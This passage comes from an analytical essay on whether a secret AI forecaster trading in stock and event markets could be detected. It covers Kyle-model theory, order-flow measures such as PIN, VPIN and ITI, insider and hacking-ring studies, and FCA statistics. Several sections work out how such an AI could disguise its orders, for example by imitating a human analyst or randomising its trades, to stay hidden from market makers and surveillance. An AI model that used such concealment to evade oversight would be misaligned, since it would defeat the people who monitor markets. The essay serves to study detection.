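| 1 | 31% | 65% |
| 2 | 56% | 85% |
| 4 | 77% | 95% |

When trading is more frequent, rival informed traders reveal their information almost immediately. Competition also makes them more visible. In the one-round model, two rivals triple the variance of order flow, while a single informed trader doubles it. Each rival expects to earn about $4,700, compared with $10,000 for the single trader. A single secret forecaster is therefore harder to find than several laboratories with equally good systems.

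A secret forecaster's predictions would partly overlap with those of weaker AI systems. Yang and Zhu (2020), in *Back-Running*, cite an earlier result that when traders' information overlaps, prices absorb the shared part very quickly and each trader's own part very slowly. The secret forecaster would therefore need to trade quickly only on conclusions that other systems could also reach.

### When nobody knows how good the forecaster is

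All of these models assume that market makers know roughly how much informed trading to expect. *A Limit Order Market with Uncertain Informed Trading Participation* (Çetin and Lin, 2026) relaxes this assumption by making the number of informed traders random. The firms that offer to trade do not know how many have arrived, but they know the probability of each number. A secret AI far better than any known forecaster would violate even this weaker assumption, because market makers would have no experience from which to estimate those probabilities.

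Suppose market makers set their prices expecting to trade against good human analysts, whose estimates typically differ from the price by $1. The secret forecaster's estimates are correct and typically differ from the price by $2. Kyle's one-round formulas then give the following results.

| Per round | Market maker knows the trader's advantage is $2 | Market maker assumes it is $1 |
|---|---|---|
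| Price rise per 10,000 shares | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| Trader's typical order | 10,000 shares | 20,000 shares |
| Trader's expected profit | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Noise traders' expected loss | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Market maker's expected loss | $0 | $15,000 |

Secrecy doubles the forecaster's profit but also makes its trading easier to detect. The standard deviation of order flow rises to about 22,400 shares, compared with the 14,100 the market maker expected. An observer who knew the normal figure would reach odds of 20 to 1 that the flow was abnormal after about 10 rounds. The market maker also loses an average of $15,000 a round, but its results vary so much that it would take about 34 rounds for the losses to reach an expected t-statistic of 3.

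Even without knowing the cause, the market maker can compare past order flow with what the shares turned out to be worth and raise its price impact to match. In the example, the first revision would raise the impact from $0.50 to $0.80 per 10,000 shares. The forecaster would then trade less, and a second revision would bring the impact to about $0.98, almost the correct $1. The market maker would be close to breaking even again and would have less reason to investigate. It would have learned that orders had become more informative, but not who was sending them or how that trader knew so much.

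These revisions assume that the market maker can measure the relationship accurately, which takes a lot of data. *Deep Investing in Kyle's Single Period Model* (Friedrich and Teichmann, 2020) trains two small neural networks, one as the informed trader and one as the market maker. The market maker's network learns from total orders and the values that followed, and the trader's network learns from its own profits. Even when the trader's orders began as noise, the networks reached Kyle's solution after eight rounds of training. But each round used 5,000 simulated trades with known values, and the rules never changed. A real company reports earnings only a few times a year, so a market maker would have to combine evidence from many companies' shares while its customers and the news kept changing.

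Some market makers cannot learn. *The Privacy Subsidy* (Nakamura, 2026) studies an idealised cryptocurrency exchange that sets prices with a fixed formula. To protect customers' privacy, the formula receives only a blurred version of the order flow. In the paper's example, a blur as large as the noise trading raises the informed trader's expected profit from $10,000 to about $14,100 a round, while the people who supply the exchange with money to trade lose about $7,100. The blur does not change how the price relates to the share's true value, so a study of prices alone would find nothing wrong.

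### Can a secret forecaster imitate an ordinary one?

Secrecy also means that continuous trading no longer hides the forecaster perfectly. Suppose market makers again assume an advantage of $1 when it is really $2. In the continuous version they raise the price by $1 for every 10,000 shares of net buying, so moving it from $50 to $53 now takes 30,000 shares. If the forecaster pushes every price to its true value, it will make an average of $25,000 a day, but the day's net order flow will have a standard deviation of 20,000 shares, twice what market makers expect.

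The forecaster could instead imitate a good human analyst. Whenever it found a mispricing, it would trade as if the mispricing were half as large. If the price were $50 and the true value $53, it would stop trading when the price reached $51.50. Market makers would then see exactly the order flow they expected.

Kyle's profit formula shows what the imitation costs. For a trader who faces a constant *λ*,

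expected profit = (starting variance − remaining variance) / 2*λ* + *λn*² / 2,

where the variances are those of the gap between true value and price. The starting variance is 4. Full use of the forecasts leaves none at the end of the day, while imitation leaves 1. The profit is therefore $25,000 with full use and $20,000 with imitation, so a forecaster with twice the expected advantage can hide completely from anyone who watches total orders and still keep 80 per cent of its profit.

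The forecaster would earn the same $20,000 if every market maker knew how good it was. In this model, perfect imitation always earns *s* × *n*, the same as a fully known advantage. All the extra profit from secrecy comes from trading in ways that market makers could notice. A forecaster that cared only about profit might therefore trade heavily until market makers adjusted. Imitation makes sense if discovery would harm the forecaster in other ways, such as competitors copying its trades or the public learning what its AI can do.

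Imitation does not hide the market makers' losses, which still average $10,000 a day because the forecaster buys shares that are worth more than the market makers think. When the true value becomes public, the price jumps from $51.50 to $53, in the same direction as the earlier orders. The losses would reach an expected t-statistic of 3 after about 40 days if there were no other news, and would take longer with ordinary news. This somewhat supports Mollick's view, although market makers could not tell from the losses alone that an AI had caused them.

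### Traders who expect to be watched

Kyle's trader hides from a market maker who sees only the total order flow. But US law requires company directors and other corporate insiders to report their trades in their own company's shares. If such an insider followed Kyle's rule, the first report would reveal how mispriced the shares were. Someone who knew that the insider bought 5,000 shares per dollar of mispricing could divide a reported purchase of 15,000 shares by 5,000 and learn that the share was $3 too cheap.

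*Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades* (Huddart, Hughes and Levine, 2001) found that a trader whose exact trades are published should add random amounts to its orders. Suppose there are two rounds, each with noise trading of 10,000 shares. In the first, the trader buys about 3,500 shares per dollar of mispricing, plus or minus a random amount with a standard deviation of about 7,100. It trades in the wrong direction a quarter of the time. In the last round it stops adding noise, because it has no later trade to protect. Its total expected profit is about $14,100, compared with $17,600 without disclosure. Disclosure therefore costs the trader only about a fifth of its profit, although prices become accurate sooner.

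A trader that continually receives new information has less reason to randomise its trades. *Kyle Meets Friedman* (Yan, Yang and colleagues) compares private information to income that a consumer can either spend or save. If the trader expects less new information in the future, it adds noise to its trades to save some of its current information for later. If it expects the supply to stay the same or grow, it uses all its information at once. An AI that produced equally good forecasts every day would do the same, so its reported trades would fully reveal its estimates, but only after it had traded on them. If it were unsure how useful its later forecasts would be, it would save more.

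Rivals can learn something similar without any official reports. Yang and Zhu study "back-runners", traders who have no view about a share's value. Back-runners detect a large buyer from its past orders and then buy too, which raises the price the large buyer pays for the rest. The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes a form of this practice that involves no breach of duty, and Yang and Zhu say most people accept that it is legal. Many trading firms therefore have the right and a strong financial reason to look for a forecaster's orders.

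In their model, the informed trader randomises its orders if back-runners can estimate them accurately enough. With 10,000 shares of noise trading in each of two rounds, the trader randomises against a single back-runner only if the back-runner can estimate the trader's first order to within about 1,800 shares. With ten back-runners, the trader randomises even if their estimates are off by about 12,000 shares, which is more than the noise trading in each round. Competition among back-runners to detect informed orders therefore makes those orders harder to interpret.

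When there are many back-runners, giving them all more accurate data can even reduce their profits and increase the informed trader's. The trader responds by adding more noise to its orders. The back-runners act on this noise, and the trader profits from their mistakes because only it knows which part of its order was random.

Studies of actual trading support part of this account. Yang and Zhu cite research on the Swedish market which found that some high-speed firms first take the other side of a large investor's order, but begin trading in the same direction if the order continues long enough. Other research they cite found that orders split into regular sizes at regular intervals cost more to complete. These firms detect large orders whether or not the buyer has special information, so a pension fund that moves money slowly could attract as many back-runners as an AI.

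### Adding the risk of prosecution

Kyle's trader considers only how his orders affect the price. Trading on stolen information also carries a risk of prison, which several recent models include. In Ma, Xia and Zhang (2025), *Wealth or Stealth?*, a regulator may investigate, and the chance of a successful prosecution rises with the size of the insider's order. The model also represents the other traders individually rather than as a single source of noise. If 2,500 people each place an unrelated order with a standard deviation of 200 shares, their net order has a standard deviation of 10,000 shares.

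Without the legal risk, the insider would trade on the scale of the whole crowd, about 10,000 shares, as in Kyle's model. An order that large might attract an investigator, so the insider trades between 200 and 10,000 shares. The size depends on the penalties and on how much a larger crowd hinders the regulator. With a large enough crowd, the insider's effect on the price almost disappears, and prices reveal much less of what the insider knows.

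An insider can also be prosecuted while still trading. In *Insider and stealth trading with dynamic legal risk* (Qiao and Xia, 2026), the regulator can stop the insider at any moment and publish the information. The insider may then trade much faster near the end, when the regulator has little time left to act. Larger penalties do not make up for weaker surveillance in this model. Criminal penalties based on how aggressively the insider traded restrain the insider more effectively than civil penalties alone, which leave more freedom over when to trade.

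### What changes when the trader breaks no law

The lawful forecaster has no reason to fear prosecution for what it knows, so the results about penalties do not apply to it. Qiao and Xia explicitly limit their model to illegal trading. If legality were the only difference, the forecaster would place the larger orders in Kyle's model and would be easier to see in the order flow than a cautious illegal trader with equally good information. Surveillance designed to catch cautious insiders might miss that pattern.

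Most of the other results still apply to a lawful forecaster, because they depend on profit rather than law. It would still split its orders to reduce price impact, and it would still randomise if rivals could read its past orders well enough to hurt its later trades. Disclosure matters less often, because a private firm has no general duty to publish each trade. US hedge funds must file holdings reports, but Yan and colleagues treat these as an imperfect signal of the funds' actual trades.

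Even when trading is legal, the risk of being copied can give a trader reason to trade on a smaller scale. Capital Gains' *Why It's Hard to Solve the Market* gives the example of a trader who can earn $1 million a year from a pattern in prices with a 50 per cent yearly chance that someone copies the strategy, or $500,000 with a 20 per cent chance. If the profits stopped at the end of the year in which the strategy was copied, the larger strategy would last two years on average and earn $2 million, while the smaller one would last five years and earn $2.5 million.

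A forecaster also has reason to be cautious for longer than most insiders. Someone who knows about one takeover no longer has an advantage to protect once the company announces it. A forecaster expects to trade on thousands of future events, and a market maker who linked its orders to one account could charge that account more on all of them. Each trade therefore puts more future profit at risk, although the forecaster can also spread its orders across far more trades.

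## Do order-flow measures find informed traders who are known to have been there?

Researchers can test whether order flow reveals informed traders by studying days when such traders are known to have been active. They learn the dates when activist investors publish their purchases, prosecutors charge insiders, or police break up a ring that trades on stolen news. They then use public trade records to check whether the standard measures of informed trading rose on those days. In several of these tests, the measures were unusually low.

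### Price impact and spreads

Public data on US shares give the price and size of each trade but not whether the buyer or the seller started it. Researchers usually count a trade as a purchase if its price was above the midpoint between the best buying and selling quotes, and as a sale if it was below.

Collin-Dufresne and Fos (2012), in *Do prices reveal the presence of informed trading?*, use these labels to estimate *λ*, the price impact in Kyle's model. They take the square root of each trade's dollar value, make it negative for sales, and add up the results in each five-minute interval. A $10,000 purchase counts as +100 and a $2,500 sale as −50. They then regress each interval's return on its total, and *λ* is the slope. In Kyle's model, a steeper slope is a sign of more informed trading relative to noise trading.

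Other measures use the spread. Suppose the midpoint is $50.00, someone buys at $50.05, and five minutes later the midpoint is $50.03. The effective spread is twice the gap between the price paid and the original midpoint, or 10 cents. Price impact accounts for 6 cents (twice the 3-cent rise in the midpoint), and the other 4 cents is the realised spread, which the market maker keeps. A cruder measure, Amihud illiquidity, divides the size of a day's return by the dollars traded that day. All of these should rise when market makers face more informed customers.

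### PIN and VPIN

The probability of informed trading, or PIN, needs only the daily numbers of buys and sells. Easley, Kiefer, O'Hara and Paperman introduced it in 1996. In their model, noise traders buy and sell at the same steady rate every day. On some days informed traders also learn something, and they all trade in the same direction. If *α* is the chance of such a day, *μ* the average number of informed orders on it, and *ε* the average daily number of noise purchases (and also of noise sales), then

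PIN = *αμ* / (*αμ* + 2*ε*).

Suppose informed traders have news on 40 per cent of days and place 300 orders on each of those days, while noise traders place 540 buys and 540 sells every day. PIN is then 120 / (120 + 1,080), or 10 per cent. The researcher has to estimate the 40 per cent, the 300 and the 540 from daily counts of buys and sells. Days without news should have about 540 buys and 540 sells, and days with good news about 840 buys and 540 sells. A computer searches for the values of *α*, *μ* and *ε* that make the observed counts most likely. This usually takes at least a month of data, so PIN cannot identify a single suspicious day.

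The model's weakness is its assumption that noise trades arrive randomly at a constant rate. Under that assumption, the daily number of noise purchases should stay within about 23 of 540 on two days out of three. In actual trading, the variances of daily buys and sells are around 550 times as large as the fitted model implies. The model can therefore wrongly classify a busy day as one with informed trading. In the example, a day with 700 buys and 700 sells is balanced, so nothing suggests that anyone knew which way the price would go. Yet the model gives odds of about 7,000 to 1 that informed traders were present, because 700 is closer to 840 than to 540.

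In 2009, Jefferson Duarte and Lance Young documented other difficulties in estimating PIN, as Nechepurenko notes in *ForesightFlow* (2026). Supporters of this approach can answer that its assumptions can be adjusted. Versions that let noise traders have busy and quiet days fit the data better, but they need more data to estimate the extra quantities.

In 2012 Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara proposed a faster version, VPIN, which divides trading into buckets of equal volume instead of days. If a bucket of 10,000 shares contains 6,000 purchases and 4,000 sales, its imbalance is 2,000 shares, or 20 per cent. VPIN is the average imbalance over recent buckets. It updates more often when trading is heavy because the buckets fill faster.

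VPIN's inventors divide all the volume in a short interval between purchases and sales according to how far the price moved, rather than labelling each trade. In a quiet market a bucket might cover 50 intervals, so random rises and falls largely cancel out, but in a busy market it might cover only five, which makes the average imbalance about three times as large even if no trader is informed. Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko argued in 2014 that VPIN mostly reflects trading volume and volatility for reasons like this. The inventors disputed their findings and defended the bulk method, arguing that the side that starts a trade is no longer a reliable guide to which side is informed. That defence has some force, because informed traders often wait for others to trade with them, but it does not remove the link with volume.

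### Activist investors

In the US, an activist investor who acquires more than 5 per cent of a company's shares and wants to influence its management must file a Schedule 13D, which lists the investor's trades over the previous 60 days. The deadline for filing was ten days until 2024, when it became five business days. Activists' private information is mostly their own plan, because a company's shares tend to rise when the market learns that an activist has bought in. In Collin-Dufresne and Fos's data, the shares beat the market by about 6 per cent from ten days before the filing to the day after it. The activists therefore knew that the shares were worth more than their price, and had weeks to trade on that knowledge.

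According to a summary of the same title by Jadhav (2016), the version of the study published in 2015 covers 3,126 filings from 1994 to 2010. On days when activists bought, they accounted for about a quarter of all trading in the share. The share beat the market by an average of 0.64 per cent on those days and fell slightly behind on the others. The purchases were evidently large enough to move prices, yet measured price impact was about 30 per cent lower than average.

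In the 2012 draft, which covers 1,725 filings, the estimate of *λ* averaged 12.35 on days when activists traded and 16.85 on other days in the same 60-day period. PIN was more than 10 per cent lower than in the same weeks of the previous year. All but one of the measures that can be calculated for a single day showed that the shares were easier to trade when activists were buying, and the exception showed no significant difference. An observer who relied on these measures would have concluded that informed trading was lower than usual.

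The draft also describes how Carl Icahn's fund bought 7.5 per cent of Chesapeake Energy, an oil and gas company, in spring 2012. The fund bought on only 18 days, and Amihud illiquidity was 38 per cent lower on those days than on other days in the period. When the fund disclosed its stake, the shares rose 5 per cent in two trading days.

Fos gives two explanations for these results. The first is that patient informed traders wait for days when noise trading is heavy, because each order then moves the price less, and buy more on those days. The second is that activists' purchases attract other traders, which makes the shares easier to trade. But activists were also more likely to buy on days when trading was heavy across the whole US market and share prices in general were falling. One buyer in one company is unlikely to cause either, so the first explanation probably accounts for at least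 part of the result.

The other explanation is that activists often use limit orders, offering to buy at a stated price and waiting for a seller. The buyer then earns the spread instead of paying it. Limit orders also distort the measures, because the seller starts the trade and the usual method records it as a sale. An activist who buys 100,000 shares this way adds 100,000 shares to measured selling.

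In the model in *Liquidity and Information in Limit Order Markets* (Roşu, 2020), a larger share of informed traders narrows the spread and leaves price impact unchanged. Traders in this model can choose between limit orders and market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price. *Informed Trading and Price Discovery before Corporate Events* (Venkataraman, 2016) reports that informed traders rely more on limit orders before bad news and on market orders before good news. The paper's explanation is that betting against a share is costly, which keeps rivals away and lets those who can do it take their time. A forecaster's bets against companies may therefore be harder to detect than its purchases.

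### Insiders who were prosecuted

Many insiders have only days to choose when to trade, whereas activists have weeks. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta (2019), in *Chasing private information*, studied more than 5,000 share and option trades that people made using non-public information about companies. Volume and volatility were abnormally high on the days of these trades. But bid-ask spreads were 10 per cent narrower than normal in shares and 20 per cent narrower in options. Like the activists, these insiders tended to choose days when other people were trading heavily.

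Ahern, in *Do Proxies for Informed Trading Measure Informed Trading?* (2020), tried to separate the effect of illegal trades from the effect of insiders choosing a good day to trade. When the information would soon become public, two measures reliably indicated insider trading: the effective spread and the absolute order imbalance, which is the gap between purchases and sales regardless of direction. When the information would stay private longer, insiders avoided days when trading was difficult, and no standard measure worked.

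The two studies can be reconciled because an insider's orders can slightly widen a spread that is still narrower than usual that day. An outside observer sees only the resulting spread and would need a good estimate of what it would have been without the insider to detect the insider's effect.

### The traders who bought tomorrow's earnings

The closest natural experiment to a trader with near-perfect short-term foresight is a hacking scheme that ran from 2010 to 2015. Hackers broke into three of the largest newswire companies, which distribute corporate press releases, and read earnings announcements before publication. They sold the announcements to a network of traders, who made more than $100 million. Companies typically sent their releases to the newswire several hours before publication, which was usually after the market closed at 4 p.m., so the traders could act on the results that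 afternoon, before other investors saw them. On 23 April 2013, for example, they traded on a stolen release from the medical device maker Edwards Lifesciences while its shares cost more than $82. The shares closed the next day at $64.60.

Edwards is a case known from court records, and it may not be typical. *Price revelation from insider trading* (Akey, Grégoire and Martineau, 2022) avoids relying on such cases by using changes in which newswires the hackers could access. A company's announcements were exposed in some quarters and safe in others, and the company had no influence over which. The paper's 2019 draft compares exposed and safe announcements in a sample of 43,991.

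If traders push part of the news into the price before the close, the price should move less overnight when everyone else learns it. For a given earnings surprise, the overnight move was about 15 per cent smaller when the announcement was exposed. Afternoon returns also predicted the surprise almost three times as strongly as usual. Morning returns predicted it no better than usual, as expected, because the traders seldom had the releases by then.

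So about 85 per cent of the news still reached the price after publication, even though a group of people had known it for hours. This is an average over all exposed announcements, including many on which the ring may not have traded. The share that reached the price before publication was as high as 50 per cent in events that the SEC reported, according to Akey and colleagues' 2026 lecture slides, *Price Revelation from Insider Trades*. This early effect was concentrated in companies with at least five analysts and large institutional shareholders, whose shares are cheaper to trade.

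Trading volume on exposed afternoons was about 3 per cent higher than normal. Volatility and turnover (volume as a share of the company's size) rose by about 4 per cent of a standard deviation, and effective spreads rose by 3.1 per cent of a standard deviation. VPIN, absolute order imbalance, Amihud illiquidity, price impact and *λ* showed no reliable change. The result for order imbalance partly contradicts Ahern, who found that it detected informed trading when the information was short-lived. Akey and colleagues suggest that market makers balanced their holdings by the end of the day. In the cases with known trades, purchases and sales were nearly equal by the close, even though the ring's orders were one-sided.

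The changes in volume and spreads are clear in a sample of this size but almost useless for detecting informed trading on a single afternoon. If turnover rises by 4 per cent of a standard deviation, an observer who knows its normal level needs about 5,600 exposed announcements to expect a t-statistic of 3. Allowing for each company's usual turnover would reduce that number, but it would still be large. The observer would also need to know which announcements the hackers could read.

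The signs are more distinctive in combination than alone. Heavy trading normally goes with narrow spreads, but the 2026 slides estimate that the additional trading caused by the hacks went with wider ones. This suggests that market makers suspected informed trading and charged more. Unlike activists, the ring could not wait for a day when its orders would be easier to absorb unnoticed. The slides also show that, even with only a few hours to act, it preferred larger companies with narrower spreads, where its trades would have been harder to notice.

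Other professionals also seem to have noticed the unusual orders. In the cases where the ring's trades are known, total volume rose by more than its own orders could explain. Across the whole sample, professionals' trading followed small investors' trading more closely on exposed afternoons. Akey and colleagues think professionals detected the orders and traded in the same direction, which would have helped to move the price. The professionals could have done this without knowing who was trading or that the news was stolen, like the back-runners in Yang and Zhu's model.

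An AI that forecast earnings from public documents would be less certain than someone who had read the announcement, so with the same amount of money it would have reason to bet less on each trade than the ring did. It could also start trading days earlier. But a large trading firm using such an AI would have much more money than a network of personal brokerage accounts, so its total effect on prices could be greater.

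### The ones who were not caught

Studies of prosecuted insiders are biased by how regulators find cases. If regulators search for unusual volume before announcements, prosecuted trades will coincide with unusual volume even if most illegal trades do not. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta checked for this using evidence from the SEC's whistleblower reward programme. Cases that began with a tip should be less biased, because a colleague or former spouse can expose an insider whose trades looked ordinary.

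The bias was large in the hacking study. The average effect across all exposed announcements was 15 per cent, but the effects in the SEC's cases were up to three times as large. Someone who studied only the prosecuted trades would have greatly overestimated how much the ring usually moved prices.

Selection may also affect what researchers believe about insiders' methods. Akey and colleagues cite research on 453 SEC cases in which almost 70 per cent of insiders did not split their trades, contrary to Kyle's model. Most insiders may be impatient, or the patient ones may rarely be caught. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta (2023), in *Legal Risk and Insider Trading*, find that insiders consider the risk of prosecution when they trade. The most cautious should therefore be the hardest to detect and appear least often in the data.

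The activist study avoids this problem because the law requires activists to report their own trades. It has a milder problem, which is that investors who stopped buying before reaching 5 per cent because the price rose too quickly never had to file, so the sample favours those who bought without moving the price much.

### Learning from known examples

Since no single measure works everywhere, a natural next step is to have a computer find a combination that does. In *Informed Trading Intensity*, Bogousslavsky, Fos and Muravyev (2024) trained a machine-learning model on trades known to be informed, mainly activists' purchases, the kind of trade the older measures missed. The model learns how volume, volatility and other public data differ between days with and without these purchases, then gives each share a daily score.

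The score, called informed trading intensity (ITI), rises before earnings reports, mergers and other company news. It wasn't trained on those events, so the rise is good evidence that it has learned something more general than how activists behave. Bogousslavsky and colleagues attribute its success to interactions between variables. For example, high volume might mean one thing when prices are calm and another when they are volatile, and a single ratio such as Amihud illiquidity cannot represent that difference.

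A high score is still weak evidence that informed traders were active in a particular share. Four thousand shares over 250 trading days give a million daily scores. If 1 per cent of those scores cover days with informed trading, a detector that flags 80 per cent of them and 5 per cent of the rest will raise 8,000 correct alarms and 49,500 false ones. Even most of the correct alarms would be caused by ordinary skilled funds or insiders, not an AI.

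Later work has extended the approach to other kinds of trader. *Data-driven measures of high-frequency trading* (Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues, 2024) used a private dataset that identified high-speed firms' trades to train models that predict this activity from public data. The models then estimated it for all US shares from 2010 to 2023, with better results than conventional measures. *An Extreme Gradient Boosting (XGBoost) Trees Approach to Detect and Identify Unlawful Insider Trading* (Neupane and Griva, 2025) used many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. A model of this kind needs examples of illegal trades, and if those come from enforcement cases, it will learn to find people who resemble those already caught.

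The same difficulty is worse for a secret AI because no list of its trades exists. Researchers had such a list for high-speed firms, so they could train a model to recognise them. A detector trained on activists or insiders might still find the AI, but only if the AI traded in a similar way.

Better data may help more than better algorithms. Nechepurenko adapted PIN, VPIN and *λ* to Polymarket, where anyone can see which account made each trade. He piloted a separate score, based on how far prices had moved before the news, and concluded from the pilot that identifying informed trading also requires information about the accounts, such as their age and where their money came from.

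### A small advantage in a thousand shares

The traders in these studies concentrated on a few companies at a time, but a forecaster could make small profits in many. Suppose it has an edge of 0.2 per cent in each of 1,000 shares every day, and each share trades $500 million a day with a daily volatility of 2 per cent. By the earlier formula for order size, it would make about $300 million a year. Its purchases and later sales together would account for about 0.7 per cent of the trading in each share. The standard measures failed to detect activists who accounted for about 25 per cent of trading on the days they bought.

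Adding up the evidence from all 1,000 shares would help an observer find the forecaster, but less than if the shares varied independently, because trading tends to rise and fall across the whole market. Suppose each share's volume normally varies by 40 per cent from day to day, and the forecaster adds 0.7 per cent to all of them. If the shares varied independently, the expected t-statistic would reach 3 in about six weeks. If market-wide swings have a standard deviation of just 10 per cent, it would take about seven years, and normal volume would have to stay the same throughout.

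Akey and colleagues could measure small changes in the hacking study because they had thousands of announcements that were safe from the hackers for comparison. A forecaster that traded every large share would also leave no untouched group of similar companies to compare against. ITI has a related limitation because it is designed to track changes within a given share over time, as Bogousslavsky's *Data* page explains. The score might rise when the forecaster arrived, but if the forecaster then traded at a steady rate, its activity would come to look normal.

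The direction of trades is more revealing than their volume. Ha, Hu and Tang (2025), in *Informed Trading under the Microscope*, estimated hedge funds' combined daily trades in individual US shares from 1993 to 2022. The funds' trades before company announcements predicted abnormal returns, while other institutions' trades did not. Researchers can therefore detect small advantages by separating one group of traders from the rest and pooling many events. But hedge funds already trade this way, increasingly using unusual data such as satellite images, so one more good forecaster among them would only slightly strengthen an existing pattern.

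The forecaster would be much easier to detect for someone who could see its account separately. With an edge of 0.2 per cent and a volatility of 2 per cent, 1,000 independent positions give an expected t-statistic of about 3 in a single day, before trading costs. If every pair of positions had a correlation of 0.01, reaching that t-statistic would take about ten days.

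## Would market prices become noticeably more accurate?

Anyone can check how well market prices predict later events, even if a forecaster keeps its accounts private. Informed trades push prices towards the truth, so unusually accurate markets might reveal a superior forecaster. In Kyle's one-round model, informed trading removes half of the uncertainty. An observer would have to measure the improvement in accuracy and work out what caused it.

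### How economists measure accuracy

Bai, Philippon and Savov (2016), in *Have financial markets become more informative?*, tested whether companies with high share prices went on to earn more. For each year from 1960 to 2014, they ran a regression across the non-financial companies in the S&P 500:

later earnings / assets = *a* + *b* × log(market value / assets) + *c* × (current earnings / assets) + industry effect + error.

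Later earnings are those one, three or five years ahead, and assets are today's. Current earnings and industry are in the equation so that prices get no credit for reflecting obvious public facts. Price informativeness is then

*b* × standard deviation of log(market value / assets).

Informativeness here is the extra profit, per dollar of assets, predicted by a one-standard-deviation higher valuation. For profits five years ahead, it averaged 4.1 cents in the 1960s and 6.3 cents in the 2000s. Between 1960 and 2010, the fitted trend in informativeness rose by about 60 per cent at three years and 80 per cent at five years, but only slightly at one year. Most of the increase came before 1990.

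This measure would be a slow and noisy way to detect a superior forecaster. Nobody can calculate the five-year figure for 2026 prices until companies report their 2031 earnings. The three-year figure also fell around 2000, when many highly valued technology companies turned out to earn little. It averaged 4.2 cents in the 1980s and 4.7 cents in the 2000s, a difference of 0.5 cents with a standard error of about 0.6 cents. The average would have had to rise by 44 per cent between those decades for the difference to reach a t-statistic of 3. Small choices of method also affect the result. In a 2013 draft, Bai and colleagues found no increase, partly because they had not adjusted for inflation or for companies that left the stock market.

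Farboodi, Matray, Veldkamp and Venkateswaran found that the rise in price informativeness came from large growth companies, while informativeness was flat or falling for smaller companies and those with less potential to grow. A forecaster with a lot of money would trade mostly in large companies, so its effect would add to an existing trend.

Dávila and Parlatore (2019), in *Identifying Price Informativeness*, object that Bai and colleagues' measure cannot separate better-informed prices from a change in how volatile earnings are. They turn the regression around and run it separately for each company:

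price = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × current earnings + *β*₂ × next period's earnings + error.

If investors know something about next period's earnings, today's price will vary with those earnings. The ratio *β*₂² / variance(error) measures how clearly the price signals them. Comparing the regression's fit with and without next period's earnings gives the fraction of the uncertainty about them that the price removes. For US shares between 1963 and 2017, the average was 5 per cent and the median only 2 per cent, so there was plenty of room for improvement. The published version, Dávila and Parlatore (2025), reports that informativeness has risen steadily since the mid-1980s. The method needs many quarters of data for each company, so a sudden change would take years to show up clearly.

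A faster approach measures how much of a price move happens before the news comes out:

early share = price change before the announcement / total price change.

If a stock rises from $50 to $51 in the three weeks before an earnings report and to $54 just after it, the early share of the move is 25 per cent. An AI that forecast earnings well should raise this figure within a quarter or two. The ratio is reliable only when the total move is large, because dividing by a number close to zero gives wild results. According to Dávila and Parlatore, the economist Brian Weller used a similar measure in 2018 and found that algorithmic trading reduced the amount of information in prices. One possible reason is back-running, which makes research less profitable.

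### The UK's market cleanliness statistic

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) publishes an annual market cleanliness statistic, which is the percentage of takeover announcements that follow an abnormal rise in the target's share price during the previous two days. The FCA's *Market cleanliness statistics 2025/26* gives 41.1 per cent for 2025 and a five-year average of 33.74 per cent. The FCA's *Delivering assertive action on market abuse* gives 37.8 per cent for 2024. It also gives 22 per cent for 2020, 8 per cent for 2021 and 25 per cent for 2022, but these come from an older method that produces lower numbers.

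The rise in 2025 may well be chance, because there are few UK takeovers. City AM's *FCA ‘concerned’ over number of takeovers leaked to press* counts 110 merger and takeover announcements between April 2024 and May 2025. If the statistic covered 110 announcements in each year, the rise from 37.8 to 41.1 per cent would be only half a standard error. With that many announcements, a rise of three standard errors would be about 20 percentage points.

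Early price moves also have innocent causes. The media had reported 42 of those 110 deals before any official statement. White & Case's *FCA finds evidence of unusual trading ahead of 38% of takeover announcements* reports that press speculation or share price movements forced 40 per cent of the announcements that began UK takeover offers in 2024. A forecaster that bought heavily could therefore move the price and hasten the event it had predicted.

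The FCA warns that analysts or journalists may have correctly guessed the target. A lawful forecaster would do the same on a larger scale, so a high figure could come from either a forecaster or an insider. The statistic would also miss a forecaster that bought three weeks early or barely moved the price.

Two other FCA measures have similar limits. In 2025, trading volume was abnormally high before 154 of 1,898 potentially price-sensitive announcements (8.1 per cent), up from about 6 per cent the year before. If the earlier sample was about as large, the increase is roughly 2.5 standard errors, but the FCA notes that volatile markets could explain it. The other measure, which was 5.5 per cent in 2025, counts trading before important news by participants who do not usually trade the instrument, trade much more in the direction of the news and make a significant profit. A forecaster that traded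 every large share every day would not meet the first condition, so this measure would not count it.

### How many outcomes would an observer need?

Event contracts allow a more direct test, because each one ends with a clear yes or no. Suppose a forecaster improves the average Brier score of market prices by 0.01, and the improvement on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.1. After *n* independent questions,

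*z* = 0.01 / (0.1 / √*n*),

where *z* is the number of standard errors by which the average improvement differs from zero. For a *z* of 3, *n* must be (3 × 0.1 / 0.01)², or 900.

These numbers describe a market where the forecaster corrects errors of 10 percentage points on events that are about as likely as not. In general, if it corrects an error of size *d* on an event with true probability *p*, the expected improvement is *d*² and the standard deviation is 2*d*√[*p*(1 − *p*)]. The number of questions for a *z* of 3 is therefore

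*n* = 36 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*².

Detecting corrections of 5 percentage points on even-odds events would take 3,600 questions, and detecting corrections of 2 points would take 22,500. Larger corrections would be much easier to detect, but traders are less likely to leave large errors in busy markets.

The calculation assumes that the observer knows what each price would have been without the forecaster. In practice, the observer can only compare questions from before the forecaster's arrival with different questions from afterwards, and some questions are much harder than others. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, Brier scores have a standard deviation of about 0.2 across questions, even when every price equals the true probability. The observer would then need about 7,200 questions from each period. Comparing prices with a fixed benchmark, such as an AI model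 that never changes, would reduce the number of questions needed, because a hard question worsens both the market's score and the benchmark's.

The questions must also be independent. Contracts on 50 states in the same election may all be wrong because of one polling error. If the improvements on any two questions have a correlation of 0.01, *z* cannot exceed 1 in this example, however many questions the observer collects. Prices also become more accurate as the outcome approaches, so the observer would have to record them at the same interval before each event.

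### What else could improve prices?

Even a clear improvement could have many causes, such as companies publishing more, data becoming cheaper, or thousands of traders adopting the same public AI. An abstract on the American Economic Association's website reports that noise in share prices has fallen dramatically since the mid-1990s, a decline that began long before today's AI. There is also evidence that AI has begun to contribute. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises research in which AI-assisted trading made prices more informative in the long run and hedge funds that adopted ChatGPT earned higher abnormal returns.

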